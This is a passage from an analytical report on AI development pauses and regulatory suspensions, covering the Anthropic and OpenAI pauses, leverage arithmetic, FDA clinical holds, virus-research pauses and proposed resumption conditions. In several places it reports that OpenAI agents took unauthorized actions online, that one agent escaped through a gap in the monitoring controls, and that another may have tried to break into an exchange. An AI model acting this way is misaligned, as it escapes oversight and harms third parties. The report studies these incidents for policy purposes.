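These estimates weaken the case for the six-week delay as a way to buy time for others, such as legislators or researchers at other organizations, but they do not settle whether it was worthwhile. Anthropic's stated aim was to improve security and alignment before training a stronger model, and the delay could achieve that even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later. Six weeks of security work could matter a great deal if thieves would otherwise have stolen the weights.

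Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may be substantial for Anthropic's next release, on which much of its revenue depends. But if the AI Futures Project is roughly right, the company gives up much less than six weeks of its research lead. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares, listed since November 19, rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though other news may have contributed.

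### From a binding promise to a voluntary delay

Anthropic made a commitment to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it introduced in September 2023 for developing more dangerous models safely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first policy of this kind to that month. Anthropic has since changed the commitment considerably, making it less firm.

In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It could loosen this commitment only in an extreme emergency, such as a hostile state recklessly scaling up its own AI. Anthropic could resume once it met the requirements.

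Anthropic's October 2024 revision made the pause more specific. The company would stop training a model that reached capabilities requiring stronger security until that security was in place. But it wrote that it might lower its requirements if a competitor was passing the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back the commitment to pause, as Axios reported in August. It said the world could become less safe if one developer paused to implement safety measures while others went ahead without them. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it was leading the AI race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Anthropic would again decide whether these conditions were met.

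In August, Anthropic concluded that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI, which was dealing with the Hugging Face attack and Astra, announced its pause four days later. Both companies were preparing to go public. Their models and problems were different, so the contrast does not prove that either made the wrong decision. But the best-known promise to pause was no longer in place when a leading company first paused training over safety.

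Anthropic's November delay looks much like what the 2023 policy would have required. The company stopped because its safeguards were not yet good enough for its next model, but it now makes such pauses by choice and sets the standard as it goes. Amodei still promises to stop altogether if the company concludes that AI can't be built safely, but he does not explain what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

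His proposals for legislation include blocking the training of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic therefore wants the law to hold every company to a rule like the one it dropped. This fits the reason it gave in February, because a law would also bind its competitors. Until such a law passes, the public has less protection than it had under the 2023 promise.

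The argument about competitors has some force against long pauses. A company that stops for years while less careful rivals continue would lose its influence over how AI develops and might prevent very little harm. But the events of 2026 suggest that the argument does not apply to short pauses. OpenAI halted training twice and remained one of the leading companies, and Anthropic delayed its next model without waiting for other companies to do the same. If a company can pause for six weeks without falling behind, it can also promise in advance to do so when its safeguards fall short.

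### Knowledge, speed and self-interest

| | OpenAI, first pause | OpenAI, second pause | Anthropic's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run for longer | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Pretraining of the next model |
| Condition for resuming | Stronger safeguards; more evidence of alignment for the largest run | Gap closed and more red-teaming done | Company satisfied with its progress |
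| Public learned of the halt | August 18, after the two-week pause | September 25 | November 30, after the delay had begun |
| Public learned of the restart | August 18 for the two-week pause; no announcement for the largest run | October 23, 22 days late | Not before January 2027 |
| Known outside approval of the restart | None | None | None announced |

Companies have advantages over governments in deciding on their own pauses, because they know their systems and can act before a government understands the problem. OpenAI's monitoring detected the September escape within minutes, and within five days the company decided to halt work on all its most capable models. The US government also acted quickly against Fable 5, but it did not tell Anthropic what was wrong. A regulator would have struggled to find the flaws that OpenAI's agents found in the company's network.

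But the companies know less than this argument assumes. After July, OpenAI acknowledged dozens of earlier incidents in which its agents had taken unauthorized actions on the internet. It ended its first pause before disclosing most of them, and perhaps before knowing about them. Outsiders have also seen activity that the company had not reported. Transluce, an independent research organization, said in September that an OpenAI agent might have tried to break into a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about this.

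Competition also gives each company a reason to judge its own safeguards leniently, even if it is honest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world will need them to defend against dangerous AI, but he adds that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A company that believes its models will protect people can sincerely see every extra week of a pause as dangerous, and that belief also suits its business.

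A similar problem affects the view that the most careful company should stay ahead. One commenter on Amodei's essay illustrated this view with invented odds: if a company thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, stopping alone looks like a mistake. The arithmetic is sound, but the company estimates both probabilities itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough to justify racing to lead by example. He grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, but says that at other times it does not.

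OpenAI's first pause is the best evidence on how well a company can judge itself. OpenAI had strong reason to be careful after the July attack, spent heavily on new controls and concluded that it could resume. Within weeks, an agent had escaped through a gap that those controls did not cover. Outside verification would probably have helped, since METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring that the company had not found, though a verifier might also have missed this gap.

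Both companies accept that they should not be the only judges. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Three weeks later, Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national safety requirements. Anthropic has gone further in practice by bringing in outside evaluators with access like that of its employees. These evaluators could establish whether pretraining has stopped and whether security has improved since November. It is unclear whether they will have any say in when pretraining resumes.

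## Which designs gave regulators leverage

A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, but if a regulator imposes the suspension, the company has to satisfy the regulator or outlast it. *Leverage* is the regulator's power to obtain a change that the company would not have made without the suspension, and it depends on what each side loses by waiting. The company complies when it expects to lose less by making the demanded change than by staying suspended. The regulator also comes under pressure as users complain, businesses lose a tool they rely on, and lawyers prepare a challenge. It can hold out only while that pressure is bearable.

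The company complies if *C* + *rL* < *TL*, where *C* is the cost of the remedy, *r* is the number of weeks the remedy takes, *L* is the company's loss for each week of suspension, and *T* is the number of weeks the company expects the suspension to last if it does nothing. If the remedy costs more than the company could ever earn in that market, even a permanent suspension won't make it comply.

### A worked example

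With invented figures for the tutoring chatbot in the opening example, the company loses €100,000 a week from the pupils it can no longer serve. The repair costs €1 million and takes four weeks, so complying costs €1.4 million. Schools send the authority 100 complaints a week, and officials would give way after 2,000, which would take 20 weeks. Waiting that long would cost the company €2 million, so it makes the repair.

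| Situation | Cost of repairing | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order lasts until officials give way | €1.4 million | €2.0 million | Repair |
| The order expires after 12 weeks | €1.4 million | €1.2 million | Wait |
| The order expires after 12 weeks, with an even chance of renewal | €1.4 million | €1.6 million | Repair |
| The order expires after 12 weeks, and a rival is taking customers | €1.6 million | €1.8 million | Repair |
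| The order has no expiry date, but there is an even chance that officials reject the repair | €2.2 million | €2.0 million | Wait |

In this case, a fixed expiry date removes the authority's leverage because waiting out the 12-week suspension would cost the company less than the repair. The authority regains that leverage if there is a real chance the suspension will be renewed.

A rival's product also gives regulators leverage. Schools that switch may never come back, which in this example costs the company another €50,000 in future profit for each week of suspension. Schools with a substitute also complain less. If complaints fell by half, officials could keep an order without an expiry date in place for 40 weeks. But if the rival's chatbot also leaks conversations, the suspension only moves the harm to another product.

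In the last row, the company may pay for the repair and still be suspended for the remaining 16 weeks. That risk adds €800,000 to the expected cost of complying, so waiting is cheaper.

### The main cases compared

| Case | Days suspended | When conditions were public | Verifier | Obtained | Left open | Power to suspend again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 29 | Day 12 | Garante, from OpenAI's letter | Notices, objection forms, simple age gate | Legality of training, accuracy, real age checks | Reserved, not used |
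| Replika, Italy | 140 until the conditional lifting | Set on day 140 | Garante, from Luka's letter, with tests later | Age gate, clearer privacy policy | Age checks that work | Not used when the age checks failed |
| Meta's AI training, Brazil | 59 | Faults at the start, final terms on day 59 | ANPD, from Meta's plan | Promised notices, easier objection, pseudonyms | Legality of training | Ban on using minors' data never lifted |
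| Grok in the Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia | 5, 12 and 22 | General demands only | Each government, largely on the company's word | Assurances about safeguards | Whether the safeguards worked | Expressly reserved by Indonesia |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 72 | Day 68 | PIPC, though DeepSeek chose when to return | Opt-out, Korean privacy policy, age checks | Deletion of old prompts | Formal correction order possible |
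| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | 18 | Never | Commerce Department, with government testers | New classifier, promises about future models | Terms of the promises, legal basis | Reserved in writing |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Over 670, with no known lifting | Never | Garante | No known change in how it handles data | All the faults in the order | Original order still stands |
| Clearview AI, Canada | Left before any order | Seven months after it left | Provincial commissioners | End of sales in Canada | Collection and deletion of images | British Columbia's order restricts a return |

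### Published conditions and deadlines

A company has reason to pay for a remedy only if it expects the remedy to end the suspension. A list of conditions strengthens that expectation, because the regulator can't easily ask for more once the company has met them all. Companies given such a list should therefore comply faster.

The two cases in which Italy lifted a chatbot suspension fit this argument. OpenAI reported compliance 17 days after receiving its list of demands, and Luka did so after 22 days. But the regulator had held talks with each company before issuing the list, so the lists may partly have recorded what the companies had already agreed to do.

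Anthropic got its models back in 18 days without any published conditions, but it met officials almost daily and could learn from them what they would accept. A company needs to know the conditions to comply, even if the public doesn't. Publishing them mainly helps others see whether the regulator got what it asked for.

A list of specific demands doesn't secure compliance if complying would cost a company more than the market is worth. The commissioners' demands to Clearview were clear, and the company still refused to delete its images.

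A deadline adds little pressure during a suspension, since the company is already losing money every day. It matters more for work the company is allowed to finish after its service resumes, such as OpenAI's information campaign. But by that point, OpenAI risked only a fine for missing the deadline.

An expiry date on the suspension itself usually helps the company or the activity's supporters, as it did in California. Worldcoin's case in Spain is an exception, because the company also faced a decision from the Bavarian authority and could not have ended its problems by waiting for the Spanish order to expire.

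### Lost revenue and staged returns

A suspension puts pressure on a company only if it stops something valuable and customers can't easily get around it. Anthropic had two models suspended worldwide while it was preparing to list its shares. Clearview had one paying client in Canada, and DeepSeek's Italian users could still reach its website. Of the three, only Anthropic made the changes the regulator wanted most.

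Meta's case fits less well, and it shows that even modest pressure can work if the remedy is easy to carry out. The Brazilian order stopped Meta's AI training, not Facebook or Instagram, and the penalty of 50,000 reais a day was tiny for a company of its size. Meta still produced an acceptable plan within 59 days. It presumably wanted the data, and the plan consisted largely of notices and a shorter objection form.

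A regulator can also keep its leverage by restoring access in stages, because a company that has recovered part of its market still wants the rest. The first stage may show whether the remedy works. The US government cleared Mythos 5 for selected institutions four days before it cleared Fable 5. Four days was too short to learn much from the first stage, but Anthropic still had a strong reason to finish the talks.

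Italy let OpenAI resume service to all users at once. The Garante could have kept ChatGPT closed to minors until OpenAI had a working age check, which would have protected children in the meantime and given the company a commercial reason to finish the check quickly. Brazil kept a similar partial restriction on Meta by continuing to bar it from training on minors' data.

### Independent checks and the threat of a new suspension

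If a regulator accepts a company's letter as proof of compliance, the company can end the suspension by writing a convincing one. The regulator then has leverage over what the company reports, but not necessarily over what it repairs. Requiring an independent check of the repair before lifting the suspension gives the regulator leverage over both.

There is fairly good evidence that outside tests can show whether a company has fixed the problem. Luka reported that it had met the Garante's conditions, but the Garante later found that children could evade the age checks. Governments restored access to Grok largely on assurances, while Reuters reporters could still get it to undress people in images. In the United States, an official said that government experts rejected Anthropic's first proposed fix and that the company made further changes. DeepSeek's old prompts are the exception, because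 no outside test could show that the company had deleted them.

After the product returns, the company may be tempted to drop a costly safeguard. If, again with invented figures, the tutoring company could save €300,000 by breaking a promise and a new suspension would cost it €1.4 million, it has a financial reason to keep the promise only when the chance of a new suspension is above about 21%. If officials have a 50% chance of noticing the breach and a 30% chance of then acting on it, the chance of a new suspension is 15%, so the company can expect to save money by breaking the promise.

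None of the regulators in the table is known to have suspended the same product twice, so companies may conclude that after a suspension is lifted they risk a fine rather than another suspension. The US threat to suspend again is probably the most credible, because the Commerce Department issued its first order within a day of Amazon's report. The AI cases therefore show that regulators like to reserve the power to suspend a product again, but not how well it works.

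### The clinical hold on drug trials

US drug regulation has formal rules for ending a halt. A *clinical hold* is an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to delay or suspend a trial of an experimental drug in people. While an ongoing trial is on hold, its *sponsor*, usually a drug company, may not give the drug to new patients. According to FDA's *IND Application Procedures*, patients already in the trial are expected to stop taking the drug unless the agency lets them continue for their own safety.

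The regulations, available online in the eCFR, limit the grounds for a hold. The FDA may halt an early trial if, for example, it exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, or if there is too little information to assess the risk. It can also halt a later trial whose design is clearly too weak to meet its stated objectives. The procedure has five main steps:

1. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor.
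2. If it imposes a hold, it identifies the trials and briefly explains why, by telephone if necessary. It must send a written explanation within 30 days.
3. The sponsor corrects the faults and submits a *complete response*, which has to address every issue in the order.
4. The FDA has 30 days to answer in writing. It either lifts the hold or keeps it, and gives reasons.
5. A sponsor that disagrees can ask for reconsideration.

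In 1997, Congress made it a statutory duty for the FDA to answer a sponsor's request to resume a suspended trial within 30 days, according to the Federal Register (1998). To protect patients, the trial may not resume if the FDA misses that deadline. The agency uses the opposite default when it has found no danger. If a trial is inactive only because nobody has enrolled for two years, the sponsor can submit a new plan and resume after 30 days unless the FDA objects.

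Such a rule would have helped Luka. It first asked the Garante on March 31, 2023, to lift the Replika order, and the Garante set its conditions 83 days later. Under the American procedure, Luka would have had a reasoned answer by the end of April if its request counted as complete. Anthropic would have gained less, because its suspension ended before a 30-day deadline for written reasons would have passed. A rule for frontier models would need shorter deadlines to help in such a case.

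Clinical holds also affect companies unevenly. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, examined 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs between 2016 and 2021. The 29 holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, and the seven over chemistry and manufacturing took 108. Small and medium-sized biotechnology companies lost a median of 15% of their market value after a toxicity hold, while the median loss for large drug companies was zero. This supports the argument about revenue, because a company with one important product has much more to lose than one with dozens.

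The FDA has clear legal powers, but it too faces pressure to justify making companies wait. Its center for biological products, which include gene therapies, imposed 115 clinical holds in 2022, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). In March 2023 two senior members of a House health subcommittee, one from each party, complained that the center seemed to be imposing some holds over problems it could have settled by discussion. In a letter published by Rep. Guthrie's office (2023), they asked how many holds the FDA had lifted and how long it had taken to do so after companies responded.

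FDA holds are only partly comparable to AI suspensions. A drug company needs the FDA's approval before it can sell its product, so it has reason to cooperate long after a hold ends. Most AI companies need no such approval, so their regulators have less leverage once a suspension ends.

### The pause on virus research funding

*Gain-of-function* research makes a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread, in order to learn how it might evolve or how to treat it. On October 17, 2014, after a series of laboratory safety incidents, the U.S. government (2014) paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. It asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Agency heads could allow exceptions if research was urgently needed for public health or national security.

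The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. An advisory board would draft recommendations, and the National Research Council would hold a conference to discuss them. The government expected these steps to take six months and writing the policy to take three more, and it aimed to finish within a year.

The pause on gain-of-function research took more than three years to lift. The White House published guidance for reviewing this research in January 2017, and the health department (HHS) wrote that adopting it would satisfy the requirements for lifting the pause. The NIH (2017), the main federal funder of medical research, lifted the pause on December 19, the day HHS released its review framework. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts welcomed the decision, though some said the framework left important questions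 open, such as how to publish results responsibly.

The government had created a procedure for judging the experiments one at a time, but had not found them safe. ASPR's *Research Reviews* records that reviewers considered four projects. They approved two that the pause had interrupted, with changes to reduce the risks, and the NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019. They found the riskiest parts of the other two unacceptable as proposed, and the institute did not fund those parts. The condition therefore led to real scrutiny, although the two approved projects had waited more than four years.

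The American pause ran past its target date because the government, which had the power to end it, lost little by being late. Researchers lost funding every month but had no way to end the pause themselves. Italy's moratorium on facial recognition has the same weakness. The American pause was better designed in one respect, because the government gave named bodies specific tasks and an order in which to do them, and the work was eventually completed.

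A second pause has followed a similar course. In May 2025, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) ordered the suspension of federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research at least until the government completed a new policy, due in 120 days. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months after that deadline.

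Even then the suspension continued. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says it would end once agencies had issued guidance and set up an independent review body. NIH's document gave the agencies 120 days to issue the guidance, while the policy itself allows 180.

The new policy also turned part of the pause into a ban. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is unclear whether research falls into that category, the policy allows funding if the review body is satisfied that it does not. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology's objection that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. A pause that lasts "until there is a policy" does not assure researchers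 that the policy will let them resume.

The 2026 policy gives its review body a way to detect broken promises. Scientists must declare whether their research falls under the rules, and the reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that it does not. A scientist or institution that fails to recognize and report dangerous research can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. As in the tutoring example, a penalty that large can deter people even if the chance of an audit is modest. It is much less of a deterrent to a laboratory that doesn't depend on federal money.

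### Objections to these comparisons

The table contains only eight suspensions, three of them imposed by the Garante, and the cases differ in the company, the product, the law and the seriousness of the harm. It can't show how many days a published list saves, or what would have happened without one. Larger samples exist in medicine, but they may answer a different question. *Analysis of Suspension of Clinical Trials for Drug Registration in China* found 298 suspended trials, about 3% of the total, but the sponsors themselves had suspended every one, so those trials provide no evidence about a regulator's leverage.

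Comparisons within a single case are more useful because the company and the regulator stay the same. OpenAI did better on the measures required for its return to Italy than on the campaign it had to run afterwards. Luka spent nearly three months asking for the Replika order to be lifted, then reported compliance about three weeks after it received a list of requirements. These contrasts could still have other causes, such as the difficulty of the tasks, but they are better evidence than a comparison of 18 days in Washington with 29 in Rome.

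Another objection is that regulators may demand only what they expect to get. Companies mostly agreed to notices, forms and filters. The Garante never required OpenAI to retrain its models, and Clearview refused the one demand that threatened its database. If regulators choose cheap remedies, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of their leverage. This objection is largely right. The record shows only that regulators can use suspensions to obtain remedies that cost a company much less than the market is worth to it. Such remedies may still be valuable to the public. For example, an objection form costs OpenAI little, but it matters to someone who doesn't want their data used for training.

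A quick lifting is also ambiguous, since either the company or the regulator may have given in. Comparing the first demands with the final terms helps show which. The Philippines settled for less than xAI had pledged, whereas the US government obtained more than a repair from Anthropic. That contrast is better evidence of the two governments' leverage than the difference between five days and 18. A long suspension doesn't prove leverage either. Italy's order against DeepSeek has outlasted every lifted suspension in the table without any known change in how the company handles Italians' data.

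## Resumption conditions for a frontier pause

Twelve days after suspending ChatGPT, the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change. A frontier pause could begin before anyone knows how to make the next models safe, so its *resumption condition* (what must be true before work resumes) is harder to write than a list of notices and forms. People have proposed ending a pause on a fixed date, when scientists and the public agree, when states can verify one another's conduct, or when a developer can show that its model is safe. Amodei, who opposes a pause, would require a set waiting period before each new model helps build the next one.

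### A fixed term

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would have affected only a few developers and left other research and existing products alone. Labs and outside experts were to spend the time on shared safety protocols.

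The signatories also wrote that developers should build more powerful systems only "once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This could have served as a resumption condition, but they didn't say who would judge whether it had been met. Fortune (2023) noted that they wanted a "verifiable" pause without explaining how to verify it. When the six months ended, the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). OpenAI did not pause any development over safety concerns until 2026.

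Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of the 2023 pause letter could reply that labs did not need a dangerous model to agree on safety protocols, and that having the protocols ready before such a model existed would have helped.

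A fixed end date is easy to check and lets companies and investors know how long they must wait. But the pause may end before the research is finished, and training would then resume, just as police use of facial recognition became lawful again in California when a temporary ban expired.

### Scientific consensus and public support

The Future of Life Institute's next proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, set conditions for ending a ban but no end date. Published in late 2025 and signed by more than 71,000 people so far, it calls for a ban on developing *superintelligence*, AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that the work will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*,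 reported that in the organizers' polling 64% of people agreed and 5% supported the status quo.

Public support depends on questions that no safety test can settle. People might reasonably reject a perfectly controllable system because it would take their jobs or give its owners too much power.

It is unclear how anyone would know that scientists had reached a consensus. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey that asked people at top AI conferences about AI that outperforms humans at every task. Of those surveyed, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. The other 62% could include people who put it at 9%, which few would call safe, but someone eager to resume could still cite them as a majority that sees little danger. A usable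 condition would have to specify whom to ask, what to ask them and how many must agree.

The condition also requires scientists to agree that a system is safe before anyone has built it. Engineers can do this for bridges because they have a tested theory of why bridges stand. AI researchers have no such theory, so the prohibition could last a very long time. Supporters can answer that this is the purpose of the condition, since they want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe.

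Even if both conditions were met, nobody would have to lift the prohibition, because the signatories wrote only that it should not end sooner. OpenAI had a firmer assurance in Italy, where the Garante promised to lift its order once the company had carried out the listed measures.

A country that adopted the prohibition alone could also fall behind other countries. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, and policy analyst Dean Ball discussed this risk in a debate on the statement, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

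### Agreement and verification between states

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to show how such a prohibition could work between countries. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors would track AI chips, and nobody could keep more than about $500,000 worth of them (at 2025 prices) outside monitored sites. People could keep using existing models.

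The treaty would have no end date. Its drafters suggest that states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of successes, experts agreed that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments had strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first. An executive council would have to agree unanimously to relax the limits. The United States and China would be its first members, so either could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely.

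The drafters defend a halt with no end date against the possible objection that it is too long. They argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that even five years might not be enough. Leaders who prepare for a long halt can still shorten it later.

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), has a more gradual ending. The United States and China reach a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and companies in several countries advance slowly together. The pause from 2035 to 2040 is part of this longer slowdown. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario and would otherwise have come in 2030. Public research would make a resumption easier to judge, because outside scientists could examine the evidence, but it would also give the same methods to any state that stayed out of the deal.

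Both plans depend on rivals reaching an agreement and keeping it. One expert thought slowing the race could be even harder to negotiate than Cold War nuclear treaties, according to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the will today and suggest starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures. They think states could detect cheating because frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips that few companies can make.

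According to an estimate the drafters cite, better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, an unsupervised run just under this limit could, in a little over four years, match what a run 100 times larger, at the 10²⁴ threshold for a ban, can achieve today. The drafters would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well, although research is harder to monitor than chips. They call such restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea.

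### Carlsmith on halting and approving

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes *red-lighting*, which only halts progress, from *green-lighting*, which approves further steps once they are safe enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues strongly for at least "building the brakes", so that society can slow down if the evidence of danger grows. He argues that if survival requires more time and nobody can slow down, the plan amounts to dying.

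Halting training requires a limit that states can check, and approving a new system also requires an institution that can judge whether it is safe. Evaluators from rival countries might then learn algorithms that each developer wants to keep secret. Carlsmith thinks this kind of approval would be difficult, though perhaps not impossible. Negotiators could postpone this problem, but they would soon need an answer if the halt did not fully stop AI development. They therefore have good reason to agree on at least a rough resumption condition before the pause begins.

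Carlsmith also lists ways restraint could do harm. An international body that decides who may train a model holds great power, and a badly designed halt could give authoritarian governments an advantage. A halt could also create an *overhang*, in which progress accumulates unused and then reaches a society that hasn't had time to adapt. A resumption condition that raises the limit in steps can reduce this last danger.

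### Safety cases and capability thresholds

Under a *capability threshold*, a company must stop when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. It may continue once its safeguards match the danger, which it usually argues in a safety case. This comes closest to past suspensions, because it involves a finding, a remedy and someone to check the remedy. Amodei wants the government to be able to block a model's release, and its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A well-defined administrative process, which Anthropic did not receive when it lost Fable 5, would guard against arbitrary or secret decisions.

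Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published by the AI Futures Project, gives as one of two main arguments against relying on safety-case-based pacing now that it may act too late and address too little. A company with poor security can have its algorithms stolen even if it never deploys a dangerous model. Westover compares the method to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. Other countries may also doubt a promise to stop in the future, whereas a company that slows down today shows that it is serious.

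The other argument is that nobody knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects dangerous development would then continue with the auditors' approval. OpenAI's experience in September supports this worry, because its safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, but it did.

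Other members of the same group are more hopeful about the long run. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that a risk limit enforced by independent assessors is probably the ideal system if a government can run it well. Companies could then advance whenever they had a strong case. The paper's illustrative limit is less than 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114). Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable.

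Lifland also agrees with Amodei that the government should have the power to block models. He expects judgements to be disputed under any procedure, but prefers that to letting companies weigh the risks and benefits of their own work. They disagree mainly about what should slow development in the meantime. Amodei would block models whose safety lags behind their capabilities, whereas Lifland and Westover want a limit that applies before anyone has proved a particular model dangerous.

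### Waiting periods and caps on research computing

Amodei has proposed barring companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after training it. During that time, a company could still release the model to customers and train others. Unlike Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait, this one would be required by law. A qualified agency could extend it substantially, but would have to identify a reason before the deadline, because the wait would otherwise end automatically.

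Lifland finds the idea promising but too weak at this length. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, he estimates a median delay of about two months for the full automation of AI research and about three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work, with high uncertainty. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and gets a similar result for superintelligence. The delay is short because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Any error in the forecasting model would affect both estimates, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

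If the estimates are roughly right, the wait would gain about a third of the one extra year that Amodei gave as his minimum for using time well. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After seeing the 14-day offer, he changed the lower speed from 50 to 85.

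Amodei's best answer is that the agency could lengthen the wait. Westover suggests six months, and Lifland and colleagues suggest perhaps nine, so the two sides could agree on the mechanism and argue about how long the wait should be.

The AI Futures Project would also limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this would work:

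1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips.
2. It classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable.
3. It publishes the shares, and an independent auditor verifies them.
4. It keeps the share for capability research below a cap and uses the rest to serve customers or study safety.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the *intelligence explosion*, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. That is several times the delay from the waiting period. In their example of a company today, capability research uses 64% of the computing power. They admit that many jobs are hard to classify because safety work can also make a model more capable, and they are not very confident in any detail.

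Westover's criticism of safety cases is persuasive for now, because auditors can count chip-hours more reliably than they can judge whether a new kind of system will stay under control. But a count of chip-hours can't show that raising the cap is safe. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the extra year to reach a more durable agreement, and Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment. Both plans therefore still require a judgement about safety, and the cap provides time to prepare for it.

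### Whether a paused industry would restart

Some people oppose any pause, no matter how carefully governments define the conditions for ending it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that rapid progress depends on investors' confidence. If a pause broke that confidence, companies would struggle to raise the money again, and AI would advance only as fast as chips improved. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, but is more open to adjusting the speed of development.

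Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely. She compares people who fear one to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people will not forget about AI if it is as useful as its supporters believe.

Past halts give each side some support. Amazon and the Italian parliament kept extending suspensions of facial recognition although many people still wanted the technology. The US government ended its first pause on dangerous virus research two years late, and later turned part of the second into a ban. Wanting the benefits is not always enough to end a halt. But Amazon lost little by staying out of one small market, whereas AI companies and their investors would lose enormous sums and press hard to resume. For frontier AI, an early and poorly justified restart seems more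 likely than a permanent stop. wolajacy's point about investors is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's pauses were too short to show how a year without new models would affect funding. Publishing the condition for resuming and reporting regularly on progress towards it might help investors to wait.

### What carries over from past suspensions

| Proposal | What would end the halt | Who would decide | If nobody acts |
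|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | At least six months pass | Nobody named | Training resumes |
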